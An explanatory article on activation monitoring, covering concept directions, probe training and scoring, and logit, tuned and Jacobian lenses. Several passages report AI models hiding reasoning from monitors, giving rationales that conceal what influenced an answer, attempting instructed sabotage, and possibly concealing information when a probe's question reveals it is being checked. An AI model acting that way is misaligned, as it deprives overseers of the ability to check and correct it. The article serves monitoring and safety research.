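# Activation monitoring: reading the concepts active inside a language model, and what they show about its reasoning

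## What activations are and what a reading of them can claim

Activation monitoring means examining the numbers a language model computes internally to find out which concepts it is representing. A language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text, one piece is chosen, and the calculation repeats. Each prediction takes billions of arithmetic operations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record the intermediate results, called activations. These are long lists of decimals with no obvious meaning, but researchers have found ways to recover a good deal of information from them, including concepts the model never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for turning an activation into a ranked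 list of words. The paper reports that when researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model wrote only the count, while its activations represented the concepts "halfway" and "done".

Developers now read activations to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, to investigate past misbehaviour, and to monitor models in use. How much we should trust a reading depends on what activations are and on how much we conclude from it.

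### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers specific to that token. The list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, which is several thousand in a large model.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time and does much of the looking up of stored facts. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

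vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer.

Before the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. The layers do the model's computing and use the residual stream as shared memory. After the last layer, multiplying the residual stream by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the prediction. A prompt of 1,000 tokens passing through 60 layers produces 60,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long. Anyone who has the model can easily record these activations, but interpreting them is harder.

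### Concepts as directions

A single entry in an activation rarely means much by itself, but combinations of entries do. Suppose a researcher collects activations from many passages about grief and from many similar passages that have nothing to do with grief, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in activation space. If new passages about grief also shift activations that way, the researcher has found a concept direction, which is a direction along which activations move when the concept is present. To read a new activation, the researcher multiplies each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products. A high total suggests grief.

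The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this one. It says that models represent concepts as directions, that distance along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for everything active at that moment. Much of the work on activations relies on this hypothesis, which may fit some concepts well and others badly. Researchers have found a wide range of things represented as vectors. *Verbalizable Representations* lists the part of speech of the current word, the length of a line of text in characters, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and awareness of being evaluated.

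A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model surely distinguishes more concepts than that. It appears to represent the extra concepts by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition.

In a high-dimensional space, superposition causes little interference between any two concepts. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a reading of one concept picks up about 1.6% of the strength of another. If 50 other concepts are active at equal strength, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is about 11% of the strength of one concept. With 1,000 active, it would be about 49%, and the reading would be close to useless. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, and the Jacobian lens gives some evidence that this is the case.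 The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, so it has more directions than there are dimensions, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that only a relatively small number are strongly active at any one time.

The directions for concepts in a real model are not random. Those for grief and sadness, for example, presumably lie close together, so a reader built for one will also respond to the other. A raised score on a concept's direction is therefore a reason to suspect that the concept is active, but far from proof.

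### Why reasoning should leave a trace

So far this says only that activations hold concepts. The case for expecting them to hold reasoning rests on how the layers connect.

Suppose a model must answer (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out any steps. The natural method is to compute 7 first, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If one layer computes the 7 and a later layer doubles it, the 7 must travel through the residual stream, the only channel between them. (Attention can also draw on earlier tokens, but only by reading their residual streams.) A recording of the stream between those two layers therefore contains the 7 in some form.

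The argument shows that seven is present in some form, but not that it looks the same from one prompt to the next. A reader trained on some prompts works on others only if it does. The reason to expect a stable format is that many parts of the network share the same information. For example, in the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model combines the surname with "Michael" at the token "Jordan", and its MLPs look up what they have stored about the pair, such as basketball and Chicago. This lookup can't depend on which fact will be needed, because "plays the sport of" comes later and a transformer's attention reaches only backwards. At "of", attention fetches the relevant item from the earlier position, and the model predicts "basketball".

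The model could use the same stored fact in other continuations, such as an article about sports arenas, and any other basketball player's name should trigger the same processing. Using one consistent direction for basketball lets all these parts of the network write and read in a common format, much as a shared interface lets software modules exchange data. Training would tend to favor this arrangement because it is useful in many contexts.

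That reason is weaker when only one part of the network writes a piece of information and only one other part reads it. The two parts can then use a format that no other part uses, which a reader built from other texts will miss. A step that begins and ends inside a single layer never enters the residual stream. Reading activations should therefore reveal the intermediate results that many parts of the model use, but may well miss the others.

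### Why written reasoning no longer suffices

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes no mathematics, which raises the question of why activations are worth reading.

Written reasoning has been informative partly because models needed it to solve longer problems. One pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, since each layer depends on the output of the one before. The model gets past this limit by writing an intermediate result as text and reading it on the next pass. Long reasoning therefore tends to appear in the text, while reasoning short enough for a single pass can stay in the activations. The amount of reasoning that fits in the activations grew in 2026.

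Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Access to Mythos is restricted, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, so the general public already has access to a model with this ability.

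OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar shift in more detail. The company had Astra carry out tasks, then had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only Astra's written reasoning in one condition, only its actions and outputs in another, and both in a third. OpenAI scored the monitor on how many true cases it caught and how many innocent ones it did not flag.

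Given only the written reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning. A gap remained in two sets of tasks, one of which used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. On those questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it.

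OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about their own written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In stretches of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Both older models wrote the name of their candidate in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the right answer, so it must have retrieved the name without leaving any trace of it in the written reasoning.

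Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside innocent-looking text. When the company told Astra to commit sabotage in secret as a test, a specialised monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. The remaining concern is misbehaviour simple enough to need no written reasoning, and that category is growing. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

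### Encoded, used, explanatory

In the "Jordan" example, the model has retrieved both Chicago and basketball. A good reading of the activations would include both, but Chicago contributes nothing to the prediction "basketball". A list of active concepts shows what information is available to the model, while an investigator usually wants to know what the model did with it. Three increasingly strong claims about a concept are easy to confuse. The concept is encoded if someone can recover it from the activations, used if changing it changes the output, and explanatory if it is why the model took a particular action.

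An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how much the three can differ. Goel, Gurnee, Wang and Batson gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The team traced the errors to features, which are concept directions that an automated method extracts from activations, and particularly to one they associated with refusal.

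Someone who claims only that refusal is encoded needs a reader that separates cases where the concept is present from cases where it is absent, on questions that weren't used to build the reader. Every harmful version of a question contains an extra statement, so a reader could still score perfectly by detecting that statement instead of refusal. Researchers call anything that accompanies the concept in this way a confound. A fair test would add harmless statements to the other questions.

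To claim that the model uses the concept, a researcher has to intervene on its activations. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a concept direction while the model runs. Ablation means removing the part of the activation that lies along that direction. Goel and colleagues steered against the single refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%, about 120 of the 129 questions. They also found that features for detecting harm combined with the refusal feature to lower the model's attention to the correct answer. These results are strong evidence that the model used the refusal feature, much stronger than a detector could provide. Researchers usually check such results by pushing equally hard along an unrelated direction, because any large enough disturbance can change an output.

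Explaining a particular answer requires further evidence. The model still got 62 questions right with the harmful statement in place, so the statement alone does not determine the outcome. Around nine answers were wrong even with steering. To explain why Haiku got question 17 wrong, a researcher has to intervene on that question, see whether the answer letter changes, and address rival explanations. One is that the model may come to treat the wrong answer as factually correct in a harmful context. Goel and colleagues tested this and other explanations.

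Saying that Haiku withheld the answer from a dangerous user implies something like a plan, but the accuracy figure gives little support to a consistent one. With two options, a model that set out to answer wrongly every time could score close to zero, whereas 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. That score fits a model that has lost access to the right answer at least as well as one that is hiding it. It cannot distinguish between the two, since a model could also withhold the answer on half the questions and answer the rest honestly. To establish a plan, an investigator would need to find its intermediate steps in the activations and show that the wrong answers depend on them.

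### How to score a detector

Most readings assign each case a score and flag the cases that score above a threshold. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of cases with the target property that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so moving the threshold can make either one look good on its own.

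AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen genuine case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it ignores how rare the genuine cases are, which in practice often decides whether a detector is useful. For example, if a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate monitors a million conversations, of which 100 involve the target behaviour, it catches 90 of those and also flags 9,999 innocent conversations. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though a detector like this could easily have an AUROC above 0.95.

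All these measures compare a detector's output with the label assigned to each case, so they can support the claim that a concept is encoded, but they don't show whether the model used it. A detector for Chicago at the token "Jordan" could score a perfect 1 even if the model would have said "basketball" without encoding Chicago.

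## Training a probe for a concept chosen in advance

The simplest way to read a concept from activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes in an activation and returns a score for that concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks. They trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the classifiers' error rate fell from 94% near the start of the network to 31% at the end. A later layer can't contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one, so the layers in between must have put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

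Probes on language models work the same way, but they usually target a concept the researcher has chosen, such as whether a conversation could lead to serious harm. To build one, researchers define the concept, collect labelled examples, choose a layer and a set of tokens, fit the probe, set a threshold, and test the probe on new data. Fitting is quick, and the probe's quality depends mostly on the other steps.

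### Defining the concept and collecting examples

A probe can learn only the distinction in its labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. To make the labels, they had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. They labeled texts rated 1 to 3 as low-stakes and those rated 8 to 10 as high-stakes, and discarded the rest, along with any text that GPT-4o rated with low confidence.

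People don't fully agree on what counts as high-stakes. Two researchers who rated a sample of the test data by hand agreed with each other on 77.6% of texts and with GPT-4o on 86.7%. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable, but a probe trained on them may pick up GPT-4o's particular way of labeling high stakes.

The examples without the concept, called negative examples, matter as much as those with it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a probe for sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the model had disagreed with the user in every negative example, the probe could have succeeded by detecting agreement. They therefore included cases in which the user was right and the model agreed, which made up 29% of the negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes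 Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, took a similar precaution with dishonesty by using only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral wording, so that ignorance could not explain a false answer under pressure.

The examples can be real or synthetic. Real examples resemble the inputs the probe will process in use, but they may be scarce, private or expensive to label. Synthetic examples are cheap to generate, and the researcher controls what varies between them, but the model that writes them may overuse stock phrases. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words.

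They switched to a two-step method. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste near a fishing town and a school composting project that pupils had lost interest in. It then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. The messages varied in tone, length, style and language. The team also trained a classifier that only counted words. It reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data using words like "crisis" and "emergency". The team removed the examples with the most predictive words, which left about 8,000.

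Some probes need far fewer examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction for awareness of being tested that came from 16 pairs of prompts. For rare misbehaviour, a developer may have only a handful of genuine cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negative examples help in that situation. They trained probes for spam and for dishonesty on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or all they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Using all the negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared.

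They also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but using GPT-4o mini to multiply them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit its style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so probes for subtler behaviour may perform worse than these did.

### Choosing the layer

The first layers mostly represent the current word and the last ones prepare the next word, so the middle of the model is the natural place to look for a concept that depends on the meaning of a passage. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine language models and 24 text-classification tasks, with more than 54,000 probe evaluations. In all nine models, probes worked best 50% to 70% of the way through.

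The choice of depth mattered less than which part of the layer they read. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth while still reading the residual stream raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. At the same depth, reading the normalised copy of the residual stream that the layer passes to its MLP raised accuracy by 2.4 points. They chose that position after seeing the results on the same tasks, so the gain on a new task may be smaller. Most safety probes still read the residual stream.

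The best layer to read varies with the concept and the model. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, 39% of the way through. Bajwa and Poesio trained high-stakes probes on part of the same data, but in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and chose layer 20 of 32, or 63%, after a search. The best layer for deception in that model was 12, but probes at every layer from 11 to 20 scored nearly perfectly on the training data. A developer can therefore often miss the best layer by a few without losing much performance.

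Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. They split the training examples into, say, five parts, fit a probe on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They then pick the layer whose probes have the best average score. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes using this method to choose the layer, the way of combining tokens and the strength of regularisation (explained below) together.

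All versions of a problem have to go in the same part of the data, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026). Otherwise, a probe can score well by matching near-copies. Another option is to use several layers instead of choosing one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an ensemble of six linear probes at depths from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

### Choosing the tokens

A text of 500 tokens has 500 activations at the chosen layer, but the developer wants one verdict for the whole text. One decision in combining them is which tokens to include. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the opening instruction told the model to be either honest or deceptive, so including it would have revealed the label. They used only the tokens of the model's own statement, which in one example was 7 tokens out of 56. In the high-stakes data, they used all the words but left out the formatting markers, which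 were the same in every text and made up 53% of the tokens.

The other part is how to combine the tokens, which researchers call pooling. Here a_t is the activation at token t, θ is the probe's direction, and s_t = θ · a_t is that token's score, where the dot is the same multiply-and-add step as in the grief example. The table gives the four main pooling rules for a text of T tokens.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text | Where it should work |
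|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | The evidence comes at the end, or the model has gathered it there |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T | The evidence is spread through the text |
| Maximum | the largest s_t | One word or sentence settles the matter |
| Attention | sum of w_t × s_t, where w_t is proportional to exp(q · a_t) and the weights add up to 1 | Some tokens matter much more than others, and a second direction q, fitted together with θ, can pick them out |

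The reason to probe the last token is that attention reaches only backwards, so no other token can draw on the entire text. But the model uses that position mainly to predict the next token, and the activation there may not retain everything from earlier in the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the information from earlier tokens as reaching later ones "compressed and filtered".

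Probes for high-stakes conversations work better when they read every token instead of only the last. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention pooling, mean pooling and a "softmax" rule that weights each token by its own score, while the last-token probe did consistently poorly. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with about 0.69 for their last-token probes.

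Their sycophancy results were the opposite. The model's replies all followed a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and only the final word showed whether the model was agreeing with the user. The best last-token probe reached 0.879 on new questions, and the mean-pooled probes came last because they averaged one informative word with a dozen uninformative ones. Attention pooling scored close to the best on both concepts, which is a reason to prefer it when there are enough examples to fit the second direction.

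Maximum pooling is risky because one misleading word can decide the outcome. It also does badly when the direction was fitted at a different position in the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that when directions fitted at the last token were applied to every token, taking the maximum was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a very long input, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

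### Fitting the probe

With one activation per text, the remaining task is to find a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method is the subtraction of averages from the grief example, known as difference in means:

θ = (average of the high-stakes activations) − (average of the ordinary activations)

Suppose activations had only three entries. Ordinary texts average (1, 0, 2) and high-stakes texts average (3, 1, 2), so the direction, their difference, is (2, 1, 0). The ordinary average scores 2×1 + 1×0 + 0×2 = 2 on this direction, and the high-stakes average scores 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×2 = 7. The midpoint, 4.5, can serve as the threshold. A new text with the activation (3, 0, 7) scores 2×3 + 1×0 + 0×7 = 6, so the probe flags it. The unusual 7 doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average in the third entry.

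*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, used this method as a classifier under the name mass-mean probing. It needs no tuning and works with very few examples, but it ignores how much each entry varies within a group. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 4 within both the ordinary and the high-stakes texts, and the second has a variance of 0.25. A difference of 2 in the first entry is then weaker evidence than a difference of 1 in the second. Dividing each entry of the direction by its variance gives (0.5, 4, 0), with a midpoint of 3. The same new text now scores 1.5, which is below the midpoint, so the probe does not flag it.

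The full version of this correction also accounts for entries that vary together:

θ = Σ⁻¹ × (difference in means)

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ contains more than 8 million separate numbers, so estimating it well takes a lot of data.

Logistic regression takes a different route. It turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

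The vector w is the probe's direction, x is the activation and b is a constant that shifts the boundary. If w were (2, 1, 0) and b were −4.5, the new text from the toy example would have a total of 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Fitting means searching for the w and b that minimise

average of log(1 + e^−y(w · x + b)) + λ × (squared length of w)

where y is +1 for high-stakes texts and −1 for ordinary ones. A high-stakes text with a total of 3 adds only 0.05 to the first term before averaging, but an ordinary text with the same total adds 3.05. The fit therefore depends mostly on texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, whereas difference in means gives every text equal weight.

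The second term, regularisation, keeps the weights small. This is needed because with 4,096 entries per activation and only a few hundred training examples, some direction will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A larger λ makes it harder for the probe to fit such coincidences.

Logistic regression is usually the better detector when there are plenty of examples, though the gap can be small. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test, with mean pooling for both methods, it scored 0.774 and difference in means scored 0.737. On sycophancy, difference in means at the last token did best. Difference in means is also often better for steering, so some researchers fit both.

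The two methods can find very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that both cleanly separated the same two classes in Llama-3.1-8B, but the average overlap between their directions was only 0.069. Identical directions would have an overlap of 1, and random directions about 0.016. Evidently many directions can separate the same examples, so a probe that separates them well hasn't necessarily found the direction the model itself uses.

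### Setting the threshold and testing

The midpoint is a reasonable threshold if the two groups are equally common and equally spread out, and if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Some researchers use zero instead, as in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), but this makes sense only if zero lies between the two groups' scores. In the toy example, a threshold of zero would flag the average ordinary text, which scores 2.

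For monitoring, it is usually better to set the threshold according to how many false alarms the developer can accept. A developer willing to flag 1% of ordinary texts can score a large set of them and use the score that only 1% exceed. The set has to be large because with 200 texts, the threshold would depend on just two of them. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted total of errors, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. With either method, the texts used to set the threshold shouldn't also be used to fit the probe or to report its final performance.

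Testing a probe on texts from a new source is better than testing it on more examples from the training source, which mainly shows that the fitting worked. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes had AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on held-out synthetic examples, but each probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. The AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' probe fell much less, from above 0.99 to an average of 0.916 over six outside datasets. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the difference comes from their smaller model, but McKenzie and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B still averaged 0.887, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples, about 3,000.

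A probe's score also needs to be compared with that of a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, because such a classifier may do much better than guessing. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the best probe scored 0.97 and a surface-feature classifier scored about 0.80, so using the activations improved the score by about 17 points.

### How well the high-stakes probe worked

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probe with the alternative of having a language model read each conversation and judge it. Five of their six test sets contained real text: conversations involving harmful requests, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and hostile prompts in several languages. The sixth contained synthetic conversations in which a model used software tools. Half the texts in each set were high-stakes.

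They built the competing monitors by prompting or finetuning language models. For the prompted monitors, they gave a model the conversation and compared how likely it was to continue by calling the conversation high-stakes or low-stakes, using the best of four prompts for each model. For the finetuned monitors, they replaced a model's final layer with a classifier and trained the entire model on the same synthetic data as the probe.

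The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, which was higher than that of any monitor with 1 billion parameters and similar to those of monitors with 8 to 12 billion. Prompted Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did better. The paper gives two different averages for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best monitor caught 55%. Both figures would probably be lower in real use, because the test sets left out ambiguous cases.

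The probe's great advantage is that it needs little computation. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, and the attention probe needs two operations for each entry, or about 16,000 per token. A monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. This comparison leaves out training and assumes that the developer is already running Llama-3.3-70B to answer the user, so the activations require no extra computation.

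Because the probe takes far less computation than a language model, it is natural to use the two together. The researchers ran the probe on every text, sent the texts with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those texts. With most of the monitors, the combination did better than either part alone. It nearly matched prompted Llama-3.3-70B with much less computation.

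McKenzie and colleagues also found that further training on 32 real, labelled texts from the setting where the probe would be used raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Training on 256 texts raised it above 0.97, better than any prompted monitor. They didn't give the finetuned monitors the same extra training, so this comparison favours the probe. The synthetic data was still useful, because probes trained on both kinds of data did better than probes trained only on the 256 real texts. Using both looks best for a developer who can label a few hundred real conversations.

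The filtering missed some causes of error. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could miss a request for advice on "responsible money laundering", and jokes sometimes lowered its score on serious requests. In other cases, the text didn't contain the information the probe needed. For example, looking up a stock price is a routine task unless the model is doing it for a company that will trade on the answer.

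### Asking a question first, or probing features

A plain probe depends on whatever the model happened to represent while doing something else. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI tested two ways to improve on this, using a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, telling whether GPT-4o had answered obscure factual questions correctly, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

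In the first method, prompted probing, they put the passage into a new prompt, followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" They then applied logistic regression to the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that position.

The second method used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It took the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the passage, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted logistic regression to those. For harassment, just 10 features were enough to be competitive when training data was plentiful.

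Prompted probing beat a plain last-token probe by the widest margin when there were few labelled examples. With more examples, SAE probing did about as well as prompted probing. SAE probing beat the plain probe on most tasks except film reviews, where it did worse with few examples. The last token of a review apparently contains most of the information about whether it is positive, so taking the maximum over all tokens mainly added noise. Using the SAE features at the last token alone removed most of the problem. Combining prompted probing with SAE features gave no substantial further gain.

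The methods also differed in how well they worked on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test across conversation formats. Prompted probing did at least as well as the plain probe in all four comparisons, while SAE probing did worse in two of them. SAE probing is therefore a riskier choice for a developer who expects live traffic to differ from the training data.

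They also tried asking GPT-4o the question directly. This requires no labelled examples, and it was hard to beat when examples were scarce. With enough examples, all three kinds of probe could beat it, by a wide margin on the factual questions. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* reports a similar gap for finding vulnerable code, with probes right 72% to 77% of the time and the same models' yes-or-no answers right about half the time. In both comparisons, the models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning would probably have improved their answers.

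Which method to use depends mainly on how much compute the developer has. Prompted probing means running the model again on every passage, which loses most of the compute savings that made the high-stakes probe attractive. Putting the question only at the end takes less compute when there are several concepts to check, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for each question. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train but adds much less afterwards. If the developer has too little compute for either, Tillman and Mossing recommend a plain probe with as many labelled examples as possible. They also mention that a much smaller model, finetuned on more data, matched or slightly beat their best probes at detecting harassment and violence.

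Prompted probing has another drawback if the model might be untrustworthy. The question reveals that someone is checking the passage, and a model could respond by concealing information about its own harmful output. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of this in GPT-4o, but they point out that a plain probe avoids the risk because it reads activations the model has already produced, without adding a question.

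## Reading activations as a list of words

A probe detects only the concept someone trained it to detect. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that takes any activation and lists the concepts in it. A lens does this by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary and ranking them. It needs no labelled examples, because it reuses the unembedding matrix, which the model already uses to turn activations into token scores. But this matrix fits the last layer, and the hidden steps of a calculation usually occur in the middle layers.

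### The logit lens

The simplest lens ignores that difficulty. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes an activation h from any layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation to a standard size, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

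*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gave words that could follow "has" in almost any sentence, such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The early readings are poor because a middle layer need not store a concept along the direction that the unembedding matrix uses for it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that each layer can use whatever direction suits the layers after it, and only the last few have to match the matrix. If layer 10 stores "spider" along one direction and later layers move it to another, the logit lens reads the wrong direction at layer 10 and lists words whose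 directions happen to overlap with the activation. On some models, including BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens fails entirely.

### The tuned lens

An obvious remedy is to fit a translation for each layer. Belrose and colleagues did this with the tuned lens, which multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b before it applies the unembedding:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A h + b))

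The tuned lens uses a matrix A and a vector b, trained to bring its result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. It therefore predicts the output well, but it can leave out the steps that lead to that output.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of their prompts required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before it could give the answer, "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards. Mars appeared in some layers, but lower on the list.

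Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the problem with fitting a map by regression in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. Such a map predicts what the last layer will probably contain from what an earlier layer contains. If activations that represent Mars and a question about colour usually lead to "red", the best-fitting map outputs "red" as soon as it is given those activations. The later layers produce that correlation, so the map outputs "red" before they have computed it.

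Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix A changed almost nothing, and the improvement over the logit lens came from the bias b, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also replaces the remaining layers with a single matrix, but the matrix comes from measuring how changes to a middle-layer activation affect the final activation. A tiny nudge to one entry of the middle-layer activation slightly changes the final activation at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. For a small enough nudge, these changes are proportional to its size, so a table of ratios, called the Jacobian, describes them. The number in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final activation per unit of change in entry j of the middle-layer activation.

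The ratios differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over prompts, over tokens t, and over tokens t′ at or after t

Each layer has its own J. They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a language model's training data. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, J contains about 16.8 million numbers per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then proceed as in the logit lens:

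J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

If J leaves the activation unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Averaging keeps the effects that a concept has in most contexts and nearly removes those specific to one question, which separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose that in each of 100 prompts, a small push along some direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.3, since a model that is representing a spider may well mention one soon. In the one prompt that asks for the number of legs, the push also raises "eight" by 3. From that prompt alone, the direction would seem to mean "eight", but averaged over all 100, "spider" rises by 0.3 and "eight" by only 0.03.

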